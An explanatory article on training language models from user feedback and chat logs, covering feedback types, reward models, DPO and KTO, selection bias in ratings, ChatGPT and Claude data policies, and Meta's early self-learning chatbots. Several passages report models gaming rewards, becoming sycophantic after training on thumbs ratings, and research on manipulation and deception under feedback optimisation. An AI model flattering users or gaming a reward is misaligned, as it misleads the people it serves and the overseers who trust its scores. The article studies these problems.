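# User feedback and chat logs as a training signal for language models

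## The traces users leave and how a model can be trained on them

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one fragment (a "token") at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a huge body of writing, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions in ways people find useful. This second stage needs some record of which answers are good, which developers have mostly obtained by paying annotators to write or rate answers according to written guidelines. Chatbot users produce another record for free when they press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, correct the chatbot, rephrase a request, copy an answer, or give up and leave. An interaction trace is any record of what a user wrote or did while using a model, whether or not the user meant it as a judgement.

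Companies have several reasons to want these traces. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, point out that the traces cost nothing, that satisfied users are good for business, and that a model could use the traces to adapt to each user. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a paper from Meta, add that a trained annotator's priorities may differ from those of the people who use the product. Whether the traces make models better depends first on what they are evidence of.

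### Ratings, behaviour and wording

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a pasta recipe for four. The answer contains cream and bacon and gives quantities for two. The user replies that four people are coming and that the dish should be vegan. The second recipe is vegan but looks dull, so the user presses the button that generates another. The third has a decent tomato sauce. The user copies the ingredients, presses thumbs-up, types "thanks" and closes the window.

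The thumbs-up is explicit feedback, a judgement the user gives on purpose. Implicit feedback has to be inferred from the user's behaviour (regenerating, copying, leaving) or wording (the correction, the thanks). The opening request is also a trace, but it doesn't judge anything. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes prompts, which steer the model before it acts, from feedback, which evaluates what it did. Researchers use "explicit" and "implicit" inconsistently. Sharma and colleagues count corrections as explicit, while Han and colleagues call a heart emoji implicit even though the user has to tap it.

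The most widely used scheme for classifying feedback in users' wording comes from *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024). It has one positive category, praise or thanks, and four negative ones: the user repeats or rephrases the request, points out an error and explains the fix, points out an error without explaining the fix ("That's incorrect"), or asks for something the answer should have contained. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) uses the same five categories and excludes ordinary follow-up questions, which continue the conversation without judging the last answer.

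Training on user behaviour requires a rule for interpreting it. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) tried several such rules on companion chatbots at the company Chai. One marked an answer as good if the user kept talking afterwards, and another marked it as bad if the user regenerated it. The first makes some sense for entertainment, but in the pasta conversation it would mark the tomato sauce answer as a failure, since the user got what they wanted and left. Programming tools have a clearer signal, the accept-or-reject signal, which records whether the user accepted a suggested piece of code.

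Even a clear correction can be hard to use because it may reflect only what one user wants. If someone asks for a recipe for four and then objects that the answer isn't vegan, that correction may not apply to others who make the same request. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) extracted complaints and corrections from real chats and had a model decide which should apply to every future user with the same question. The model kept 47.9% of them. A human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of a sample of its decisions, so the figure is rough, but it suggests that about half of the corrections didn't show what other users want.

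### Four uses of a trace

A developer can put the pasta conversation to work in four ways, and they give the user very different amounts of say.

A user's request alone can be reused as a prompt for someone else to answer. OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, largely this way. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues took prompts that customers had typed into a test page and hired about 40 contractors to write good answers and rank the model's attempts. The customers had no part in deciding what counted as a good answer. The contractors had to guess what each customer wanted, and the paper acknowledges that they could guess wrong.

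Companies can also use traces to evaluate models. In an A/B test, a company randomly gives users different versions of a product and compares what they do. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem on an overly flattering version of ChatGPT, the company tries each candidate model on a small number of users and looks at thumbs, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. Even if none of this data enters the training set, a company that tests many versions and keeps the best-liked one is still selecting for being liked, though slowly.

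A trace works much faster when it is used as a training label. The user's verdict becomes the training target, so the thumbs-up on the tomato sauce answer makes similar answers more likely. OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs ratings in that same update. Han and colleagues trained a model to predict heart reactions, then used it both to forecast how users would receive a new model version and to train one.

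The last possibility is to train the model to imitate the answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues collected answers that users had praised and trained small models on 8,448 examples to reproduce them. Here the praise is used only to select which answers the models learn to copy. A draft that the user edits and keeps can be added to the same training data, and the model then learns to copy some of the user's own writing.

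### From a trace to a changed model

Copying is the simplest kind of training. Let $x$ be the conversation so far and $y$ an answer. The model being trained, usually called the policy and written $\pi$, gives every possible answer a probability $\pi(y\mid x)$. Supervised fine-tuning takes an answer worth copying and adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss $-\log \pi(y\mid x)$, which raises the probability of that answer token by token. Ouyang and colleagues started this way, with about 13,000 prompts. Because the method trains only on answers worth copying, a thumbs-down can only be used to exclude an answer from the training data.

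To learn from bad answers as well, developers train a reward model: a second model that predicts how an evaluator, whether a user or a paid annotator, would judge an answer. It outputs a score $r(x,y)$. With thumbs, the natural choice is to turn the score into a probability of approval, $p=\sigma(r(x,y))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Let $s$ be 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down. The cross-entropy loss is

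$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{yes/no}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,s\log p+(1-s)\log(1-p)\,\big].$$

If the reward model puts the chance of approval at 0.9, the loss is about 0.1 when the user approves and 2.3 when the user disapproves. Over many examples, the loss is lowest when $p$ equals the actual share of thumbs-ups that such answers receive. Han and colleagues used this loss but set $s=0$ for any answer without a heart, so most of their zeros recorded the lack of a reaction rather than dislike.

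Annotators usually compare answers to the same prompt. If $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the other, the standard assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model, is that the evaluator prefers $y_w$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. It depends only on the difference between the scores, so any part of the score that depends on the prompt alone cancels out. With thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, by contrast, a reward model can lower its loss by learning which kinds of prompt come from cheerful users.

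Reinforcement learning then puts the reward model to work. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The basic recipe, the policy gradient, moves the parameters in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y)-b)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big],$$

where $b$ is a baseline such as the average score. An answer that scores above the baseline becomes more probable, one below it less. Nothing in the formula requires a model of why the score came out as it did, and the score doesn't have to come from a reward model at all: Cursor, a maker of programming tools, uses a fixed reward for accepted and rejected code suggestions. PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, is a policy-gradient method that also limits how far one update can move the policy.

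Developers rarely maximise the score alone. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage, the KL divergence measures how far the new policy has drifted from it, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. A reward model is reliable only on answers like those it was trained on. Without the penalty, the policy tends to find odd answers that score well for no good reason, which is one form of reward hacking: raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

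The same worry is why researchers distinguish on-policy from off-policy data. Data is on-policy if it comes from the version of the model being updated, and off-policy if it comes from any other model or version. A thumbs-up from last month is usually off-policy, because the model has changed since. A reward model only partly solves this problem. The policy's fresh answers are on-policy, but the reward model scores them by extrapolating from users' verdicts on older answers. The alternative is to keep collecting feedback from users. Williams and colleagues simulate this by collecting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on each new version of the model before the next round of training.

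### Training without a reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. Their method, DPO, rests on a piece of algebra. The objective with the KL penalty has a known best solution, in which the policy gives each answer its old probability multiplied by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and then rescaled so that everything sums to one. Turning that around expresses the reward in terms of the policy:

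$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The rescaling term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, and nobody can compute it in practice. But it depends only on the prompt. When an evaluator compares two answers to the same prompt, the term appears on both sides and cancels. What is left is the first term on the right, the policy's implied reward. Call it $h(x,y)$: it is $\beta$ times the logarithm of how many times more probable the answer is under the policy than under the reference model. Putting $h$ into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of $r$ gives the DPO loss:

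$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(h(x,y_w)-h(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is larger when the policy currently ranks the rejected answer higher.

The cancellation needs a pair of answers, but most thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings apply to a single answer. User logs do contain some pairs, such as those from side-by-side choices. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest creating more from rephrased requests, assuming that the answer to the second wording is better than the answer to the first.

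KTO was designed for that situation. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, borrowed from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. Where DPO measures an answer against its rival, KTO measures it against the policy's average. Let

$$r_\pi(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},\qquad z_0=\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

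By the definition of KL divergence, $z_0$ is the average of $r_\pi$ over the policy's own answers. The value of an example is

$$v=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r_\pi(x,y)-z_0)\big)&\text{after a thumbs-up}\\[2pt]\lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-r_\pi(x,y))\big)&\text{after a thumbs-down}\end{cases}$$

and the loss is the average of $\lambda_y-v$, where $\lambda_y$ is whichever weight applies. Every term involves one prompt, one answer and one thumb. A liked answer should sit above the average and a disliked one below it, and no second answer to the same prompt comes into it. The average also blocks a shortcut: if the policy raises the probability of liked answers in a blunt way, $z_0$ rises too and the loss doesn't improve. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ let a developer compensate when one kind of thumb greatly outnumbers the other.

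In the tests by Ethayarajh and colleagues, KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters. The most relevant run kept only one answer per prompt, which removed every pair and 72% of the data. The resulting model beat a reference answer 63% of the time, compared with 60% for DPO trained on the full pairs. The error margins were nearly four points, so this shows that KTO did no worse than DPO, but not that it did better. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels in these experiments were also artificial, made by splitting up existing preference data, so the results show that the loss function works without pairs, but not that real users' thumbs are good training data.

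Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, give another reason why single labels can work. If a developer treats the policy's implied reward as a yes-or-no classifier and trains it with cross-entropy, that loss is always larger than the DPO loss on the same answers, so reducing it lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss. The proof assumes that the thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs come from the same mix of prompts, which is often untrue in a real product. For example, if a model writes well and codes badly, its thumbs-ups come mostly from writing requests and its thumbs-downs mostly from coding requests. Jung and colleagues correct for this by giving more weight to thumbs-downs on the kinds of prompt that usually earn thumbs-ups.

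### How a user differs from a paid annotator

The same mathematics applies to a user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down and an annotator's rating, but the two are collected under very different conditions. OpenAI's contractors passed a screening test, worked from detailed instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. They ranked four to nine answers at a time. Ouyang and colleagues report that two annotators agreed with each other about 73% of the time under those conditions.

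Users rate answers without guidelines, so one person's thumbs-down may mean "wrong" and another's "too long". They normally see only one answer and can't know whether a better one was available. Few users rate anything, and those who do are self-selected. When they explain their ratings, they tend to be brief. Sharma and colleagues quote complaints such as "The flow is not natural" and just "wrong". Their interviews with 16 regular users suggest some reasons, including that it is hard to verify an answer and to put into words what is wrong with it.

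Users' motives are also unknown. Williams and colleagues note that even sincere users can give misleading feedback by rewarding an answer for agreeing with them, judging it before they see its consequences, or missing something the chatbot did out of sight. Some users may also vote dishonestly to push the model towards harmful behaviour. Still, user feedback has one advantage over annotators' ratings, because annotators have to guess what the user wanted.

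### When the better answer gets the worse ratio

Self-selection is the easiest of these differences to underestimate, because more data doesn't correct it. Research on online reviews has documented it for years. *Bias-Aware Design for Informed Decisions* (Qian et al., 2022) defines it as the tendency of people with extreme experiences, good or bad, to give feedback more often than people with moderate ones.

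Suppose a company tests two answers to a question about whether an old laptop is worth repairing, showing each to 1,000 users. Answer A is dry and accurate. Answer B is warmer and compliments the user on looking after their things, but is less useful. The numbers are invented.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 800 | 600 |
| Share of satisfied users who vote | 2% | 8% |
| Thumbs-up | 16 | 48 |
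| Dissatisfied users | 200 | 400 |
| Share of dissatisfied users who vote | 10% | 10% |
| Thumbs-down | 20 | 40 |
| Thumbs-up as a share of votes | 44% | 55% |

A satisfies far more people than B but gets a worse vote ratio, even though everyone voted honestly. People who liked A tended to go and deal with the laptop without voting, while B's compliment led more of the people who liked it to vote.

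The general rule is short. If a share $q$ of users is satisfied, and satisfied and dissatisfied users vote at rates $s_+$ and $s_-$, then

$$\frac{\text{thumbs-up}}{\text{thumbs-down}}=\frac{q}{1-q}\times\frac{s_+}{s_-}.$$

If $s_+/s_-$ is the same for both answers, the ratios are wrong but still rank the answers correctly. The ranking can reverse only if satisfied users are more likely to vote, relative to dissatisfied ones, on one answer than on the other. An answer's charm could plausibly cause such a difference.

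The distortion can be large. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a deployed system whose estimated quality was 34% from raw feedback and 83% after correction. By the formula above, this would mean that dissatisfied users were more than nine times as likely to vote as satisfied ones. The 83% is itself an estimate, taken from an earlier publication of their own method, so the example illustrates the size of the problem but doesn't prove it.

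A company also can't work out how many users were satisfied from the votes alone. Answer A's 16 thumbs-ups and 20 thumbs-downs are consistent with 800 satisfied users, but also with 500, if 3.2% of satisfied users and 4% of dissatisfied users vote. The company has only two counts from which to estimate three unknowns, the number of satisfied users and the voting rate of each group. Morandi and Viswanathan had the same problem in simulations where they knew the true quality. Their statistical models' estimates were off by 22 to 33 percentage points. Adding outside knowledge of how often people vote and how far thumbs-downs outnumber thumbs-ups reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points.

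Training typically uses the votes without adjusting them. A yes-or-no reward model fitted to the laptop votes would predict about 0.44 for A and 0.55 for B, and reinforcement learning would then steer the policy towards B. Counting silence as a "no" makes the problem worse, since 4.8% of B's readers give a thumbs-up, compared with 1.6% of A's. Collecting ten times as many votes would shrink the error bars but leave the shares the same. Asking a random sample of users for a rating helps more, and Chai requests one on 5% of its chatbots' answers. But users can ignore the request, so the ratings still come only from people who choose to respond.

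## What ChatGPT and Claude collect from users and how it reaches training

A vote can affect training only if the company keeps the surrounding conversation and has permission to use it. Conversations without votes can also be used for training. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, explain on their help pages which conversations they may use, but not how many they use.

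### One conversation on a personal account

Suppose the pasta conversation took place on the free version of ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, a setting called "Improve the model for everyone" turns on data sharing by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans. If the user has not changed it, OpenAI may train on the requests, all three recipes and any files or images in the chat. Switching it off keeps new conversations out of training but does not delete any data.

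Before training, OpenAI tries to reduce the personal information in the data. It may also send parts of conversations to outside firms for annotation. If a user deletes a conversation, OpenAI removes it from its systems within 30 days, unless it has to keep the conversation for legal or security reasons or has already de-identified it and unlinked it from the account. OpenAI doesn't train on temporary chats and keeps them for at most 30 days.

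The main setting does not cover every case. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a separate switch for the wider programming environment it works in. In sessions under Daybreak, a programme for more sensitive work, OpenAI may use the content even when the main setting is off. OpenAI says this helps it guard against cyber misuse.

For user feedback, the most important exception to the training opt-out is rated conversations. OpenAI reserves the right in *How your data is used to improve model performance* to train on the entire conversation when a user rates an answer, even if that user has opted out. If someone asks for recipes and gives the third one a thumbs-up, OpenAI could also train on the first two, the correction about vegan guests and anything personal the user mentioned. OpenAI's training data from users who have opted out therefore contains only conversations they chose to rate, which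 adds to the self-selection problem.

### Anthropic's change of August 2025

Anthropic didn't train on consumer chats before August 2025, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic users face a new choice*, which quotes a TechCrunch report. On August 28, the company announced in its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) that it would train on new or resumed chats and coding sessions from Free, Pro and Max users who allowed it. Existing users had until October 8 to decide, ten days longer than Anthropic first gave them. After that, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude.

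Anthropic describes training on users' chats as the user's choice. The Decoder's *Claude users must now opt out* and Stanford CIS's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* describe it as an opt-out. Anthropic did ask every user, but TechCrunch reported that the switch in the pop-up window was already set to "on", so a user who just clicked "accept" agreed to training.

The change also lengthened the time for which Anthropic stores conversations. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives most of the current periods:

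| Conversation on a personal Claude account | How long Anthropic may keep it |
|---|---|
| User allows training | Up to 5 years, de-identified |
| User refuses training | 30 days |
| User presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Up to 5 years |
| Automated systems flag a breach of the usage rules | Up to 2 years, and up to 7 for the system's scores |

Like OpenAI, Anthropic collects more than the rated answer when a user gives a thumbs up or down. According to the consumer version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company stores the entire related conversation, including the user's custom styles and preferences. The stored data excludes raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, unless the user has copied it into the chat.

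Anthropic also detaches the rated conversation from the user's ID and doesn't combine it with that person's other conversations. This protects privacy but makes the vote harder to interpret. The developer can't tell whether a thumbs-down came from someone who gives one to nearly every response, and so can't discount it. The developer also can't connect a thumbs-up on a recipe to the same user's report the next day, in a new conversation, that the sauce had separated.

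### Why company accounts mostly stay out

The rules are reversed for businesses. OpenAI doesn't train by default on data from its Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces, or on data sent through its API, which other firms use to build its models into their own products. Anthropic exempts Claude for Work, its government and education services, and its API, including when customers reach the API through Amazon or Google.

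OpenAI's business customers can opt in to sharing data for training. According to the commercial version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, Anthropic may train on a chat if an employee rates an answer in it with a thumbs up or down. Employers can disable the rating buttons for the whole organisation to prevent this.

As a result, the sample is skewed toward personal accounts. A student's essay on a free account can enter the training data by default, while a law firm's contract review on an enterprise account usually can't. Programming is less affected than other professional work because many programmers use Claude Code or Codex through personal subscriptions. A laboratory that wants examples of other skilled office work has to get them another way, such as by paying professionals to write them.

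### Project Lily

The help pages mention annotation by outside providers in half a sentence. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media in September 2026, gives much more detail. Based on leaked internal documents and prompts, it reports that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation, and to rate and critique the chatbot's replies. The documents show contractors training ChatGPT not to present itself as human and to be less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy.

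The contractors don't see usernames. However, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they may see a summary of ChatGPT's memories of the user, which sometimes includes past uses of the chatbot and where the person may live. These details can help a contractor work out what the user wanted, but they also make the user easier to recognise.

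Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review, but only for users who have the training setting on. Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats. Meta told Fortune (2025) that its contractors help improve the quality of training data and that it limits the personal information they see.

In the pasta conversation, a contractor would have the original request, the correction and all three recipes. They could check whether each recipe was vegan and fed four people, then explain what a better answer would have contained. The user's thumbs-up would add little to that. But the contractor couldn't easily invent the request itself, in which the user mentions that the guests are vegan only after the first answer.

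Chat logs are probably valuable more for their real prompts, which paid contractors then judge, than for users' votes. The leaked documents can't settle the proportions, because Cox's report doesn't measure how much the contractors' ratings changed ChatGPT, and OpenAI also used thumbs ratings directly as a reward in the April 2025 GPT-4o update. But the contractors' task supports this inference, because contractors with written guidelines can consistently mark down flattery, which users who enjoy it have no reason to report as a fault.

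### The same division of labour in InstructGPT

Before ChatGPT, Ouyang and colleagues combined customers' prompts with contractors' judgements to train InstructGPT in 2022. Contractors wrote most of the prompts for the first stage, in which the model learned to copy good answers. But customers supplied about 80% of the roughly 33,000 prompts for the reward model and all of the roughly 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

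The contractors had to write the early prompts because people rarely gave instructions to the original GPT-3, which was built to continue a text. Once OpenAI put an early InstructGPT model on its test page, customers began to send the kind of requests needed to train the next version. OpenAI took at most 200 prompts from each customer, so that heavy users wouldn't dominate, and filtered personal information out of the training prompts.

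Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether real requests are better training material than academic tasks. They trained one version of GPT-3 on FLAN and another on T0, two large public collections of language tasks, and compared both with InstructGPT on customers' prompts. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 78% of the time against the FLAN model and 79% against the T0 model. One explanation is that the public collections consist largely of tasks that are easy to score, such as classification and question answering. Those tasks made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

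The comparison favours real prompts, but some of InstructGPT's lead must come from its reinforcement learning on contractors' rankings, which the other two models had not gone through.

### Learning from what users switch to and keep

Some products use user behaviour more directly. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router to choose between a fast model and a slower one that reasoned at length. In its launch announcement, OpenAI said it continually trained the router on signals including when users switched models, how often they preferred an answer, and measured correctness.

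Switching models is a reasonable signal for training the router. If a user gets a quick answer and then selects the slower model for the same question, the router probably chose badly. The signal fails when the quick answer is wrong and the user doesn't notice, which is presumably why OpenAI added measured correctness. The router has a much narrower task than a chatbot because it only learns which existing model to call, and this doesn't improve either model. In December 2025, OpenAI stopped routing free users automatically, Wired reported.

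In March 2026 GitHub, Microsoft's platform for storing and sharing code, moved its programming assistant Copilot towards a default like ChatGPT's. It announced that from April 24 it would train on interaction data from people on the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless they opted out. The data includes what users type, the code around it, and the suggestions they accept or modify. Business and Enterprise customers are exempt. GitHub justified the change partly by reporting that users accepted more of Copilot's suggestions in several programming languages after it began training on Microsoft employees' interactions.

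Accepting a code suggestion is closer to a test of the answer than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down is, because the programmer has to use the code. But GitHub's result concerns acceptance, and people can accept code with bugs.

### Do more users make a better model?

Technology companies often describe a "data flywheel" in which more users produce more data, the data improves the product, and the better product attracts more users. In February 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that feedback from hundreds of millions of people using the company's AI services would matter even more than the data Meta first used to train its models.

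The economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright were more cautious in *When Data Creates Competitive Advantage* (2020). They argued that the advantage depends on how much customer data adds to the product, how quickly the value of extra data falls, and how soon the data goes out of date. A smart thermostat learns what it needs within days, so the maker with the most customers gains little from their extra data. A search engine gains more because it keeps receiving new queries.

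A chatbot falls somewhere between the two. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage needed about 31,000 prompts, and a service with one million weekly users who each send a single message receives more than thirty times that number in a week. Current training takes far more prompts, but if paid people have to judge the answers, a company will run short of judgements long before it runs short of ordinary requests. Having more than 900 million users, as ChatGPT does, does little to relieve that shortage of judgements.

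A larger user base helps with rare requests. If one user in a million asks about a particular tax form each week, ChatGPT receives about 900 such questions and a service with a million users receives one. OpenAI can use those 900 questions to find out whether ChatGPT answers them poorly, but the smaller service's developer may not notice a single question on the subject.

Scale helps with testing too. Suppose a company wants to know whether a new version raises the share of thumbs-up among rated answers from a starting value $p$ by an amount $\delta$. A common rule of thumb for the number of ratings it needs for each version is

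$$n\approx\frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}.$$

With $p=0.5$, detecting a change of one percentage point takes about 40,000 ratings per version, and detecting a tenth of a point takes about 4 million. Only a very large service can collect millions of ratings quickly, which lets it choose between versions based on differences in approval that a smaller competitor couldn't detect.

The record of laboratories with fewer users counts against the strong claim. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 and Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, both among the best programming models at the time, before it trained on ordinary consumer chats. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory that then had a small fraction of ChatGPT's users, released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. It taught the model to reason mainly through automatic rewards on mathematics and programming problems, where a computer can check the final answer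 or run the code without user feedback.

These cases show that a laboratory can build a leading model without a huge log of consumer chats, but such a log may still be useful. Anthropic had paying customers and ratings from some of them. OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. If so, DeepSeek may have picked up some of what OpenAI had learned from its users. Anthropic also eventually asked users for their chats, saying they would help future models with coding, analysis and reasoning. It probably thought the data had some value, since asking risked annoying its customers.

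The flywheel is therefore most plausible for narrow products, such as code completion, where users' behaviour gives some indication of how good the result was. For general ability, a large user base seems more like a convenience, which a laboratory can partly replace by paying annotators and using problems that computers can check.

### What privacy takes out of the logs

Not all chat logs are usable for training, partly because models can memorise their training data. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021). They generated large amounts of text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked out the passages to which the model assigned unusually high probability, and checked them against the training data. They recovered more than 600 memorised passages, some containing people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. Some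 had appeared in only one training document. A medical letter that a user pastes into a chat could in principle leak the same way if the chat is used for training.

Companies therefore filter conversations first. OpenAI uses a version of its own tool, Privacy Filter, which labels each piece of text and masks eight kinds of detail, including names, addresses, private dates, account numbers and passwords. On a standard benchmark, OpenAI found that the publicly released version caught 98% of the personal details, and that 94% of what it masked was personal. If the tool had an independent 2% chance of missing each detail, it would still have about a one-in-three chance of missing at least one in a conversation that contained 20.

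The eight categories also leave out illness, debt and marital trouble. If a user describes symptoms and asks what to do, a contractor needs to see the symptoms to judge the response, so a filter can remove the name but not the sensitive details. Masking also makes the data less useful for training. In OpenAI's example, the filter masks the launch date in an email about a product launch, so nobody could tell from the masked version whether a chatbot had scheduled the launch correctly.

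Deleting a conversation has little effect on a model already trained on it. Anthropic stops using a chat for future training when the user deletes it or turns off the training setting, but the data stays in training runs already under way and in finished models. Courts can also stop a company from deleting data. During the New York Times lawsuit, a court ordered OpenAI to keep consumer chats indefinitely. That obligation ended on September 26, 2025 (OpenAI, *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands*, 2025).

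European law also requires companies to tell people who will receive their data. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that this duty applies when a company collects the data, even if the recipient couldn't identify anyone from it. Constantin reads this to mean that OpenAI can't avoid the duty by hiding usernames from its contractors. The case concerned an EU banking authority that had passed people's comments to a consultancy, so applying it to chat logs is still an inference. When 404 Media asked OpenAI where it told users that people might read their chats, the company didn't answer. After publication, it pointed to a help page.

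Opt-outs remove data less visibly. People who turn training off, or open a temporary chat for an awkward question, are unlikely to be a random sample of users. They may know more about technology or have more to hide, and their questions about health, law or work may differ from everyone else's. A company can count how many users opt out, but it can't train on their conversations, except those they have rated.

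## Chatbots that learned from their own conversations, 2019 to 2023

OpenAI and Anthropic publish little about how much their users' conversations improve their models. Researchers at Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021) and the companion-app company Chai were more open, and between 2019 and 2023 they published experiments with much weaker chatbots, built mostly for small talk.

### The self-feeding chatbot

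Chatbots of the time learned by imitating conversations between people, which were expensive to collect. Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, built a "self-feeding" chatbot that gathered more training examples while it talked. It ranked about 128,000 replies that people had written and sent the highest-ranked one, rather than composing its own sentences.

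A second model estimated the user's satisfaction from the conversation, including their latest message. Training it took only 1,000 rated examples, because a message like "What are you talking about?" is easy to recognise as a complaint. The researchers also tried using the chatbot's uncertainty about what to say as a sign of trouble, but this worked much worse because many questions have several good answers.

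If the estimated satisfaction was above 0.5, the user's message became a new example for the chatbot to imitate. If it was lower, the chatbot apologised and asked, "What should I have said instead?" It then learned to predict the user's answer as a side task, using the same parameters it used to choose replies.

Training a chatbot to imitate the user makes sense for small talk, where both sides play the same role. In the pasta conversation the roles differ, so the chatbot would learn to say that four people are coming to dinner, as the user did, instead of learning how to reply.

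To test the chatbot, the researchers had it pick the real human reply out of 20 candidates. After training on 20,000 examples from conversations between people, it was right 30.3% of the time. Adding 60,000 messages to imitate and 60,000 answers to its question raised this to 39.7%. The same additions helped less when the chatbot started with more human examples. With 131,000, they raised its accuracy from 44.7% to 46.3%.

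About 20,000 answers to the chatbot's question helped as much as 60,000 messages it was trained to imitate, probably because each answer concerned an apparent mistake. Fresh answers helped slightly more than old ones. Retraining the chatbot halfway through collecting 40,000 answers raised its accuracy by 0.4 points. Training the chatbot on its own replies lowered its accuracy from 30.3% to 22.7%, even when the researchers kept only replies that seemed to have pleased the user.

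Hancock and colleagues showed that a chatbot could get useful training data from conversation alone, without buttons or ratings during use. But the people who talked to it were crowdworkers, who are paid to do small tasks online, so the experiment couldn't show whether ordinary users would answer the question as willingly.

### Which kind of feedback helped most

Meta next compared several kinds of feedback on the same conversations. *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (Xu, Ung and colleagues, 2022) used two chatbots that could search the internet, BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR. Each wrote a search query, drew on the results and composed a reply. Crowdworkers marked every reply as satisfactory or not. For each bad reply, they explained the problem in their own words, identified the step that had failed and supplied a correction. The dataset has more than 210,000 messages.

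The table gives the share of replies that crowdworkers rated as good after each kind of training.

| Feedback used for training | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Explanation in the worker's own words | 37.0% | 51.3% |
| Good-or-bad label | 37.8% | 55.5% |
| A better final reply | 40.3% | 52.2% |
| Corrections to the step that failed | 42.0% | 56.7% |
| Corrections to the step plus good-or-bad labels | 47.0% | 59.1% |

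The good-or-bad results come from a method called Director, which gives the model a second output that estimates whether each possible next token belongs in a good reply. The model combines this estimate with the token's ordinary probability as it writes.

Correcting the failed step helped more than any other single kind of feedback, perhaps because it shows which step went wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks what is happening in F1, and the chatbot describes a statistical measure of that name. The corrected query "Formula 1 news" shows that the search went wrong, while a thumbs-down could also mean that the writing did.

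Such corrections take effort. Xu and colleagues used paid workers and warned that asking ordinary users for detailed feedback could put them off. Less detailed feedback is a weaker signal but easier to collect, and combining it with corrections gave the best result for both chatbots.

### BlenderBot 3 and its hostile users

In August 2022, Meta opened a chatbot to the public partly to collect chat logs and user feedback. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes the 175-billion-parameter model, which ran on a website for adults in the United States. Users could rate each message thumbs-up or thumbs-down and choose a reason for a thumbs-down. The researchers planned to retrain the model in large batches, so it wouldn't change during a conversation.

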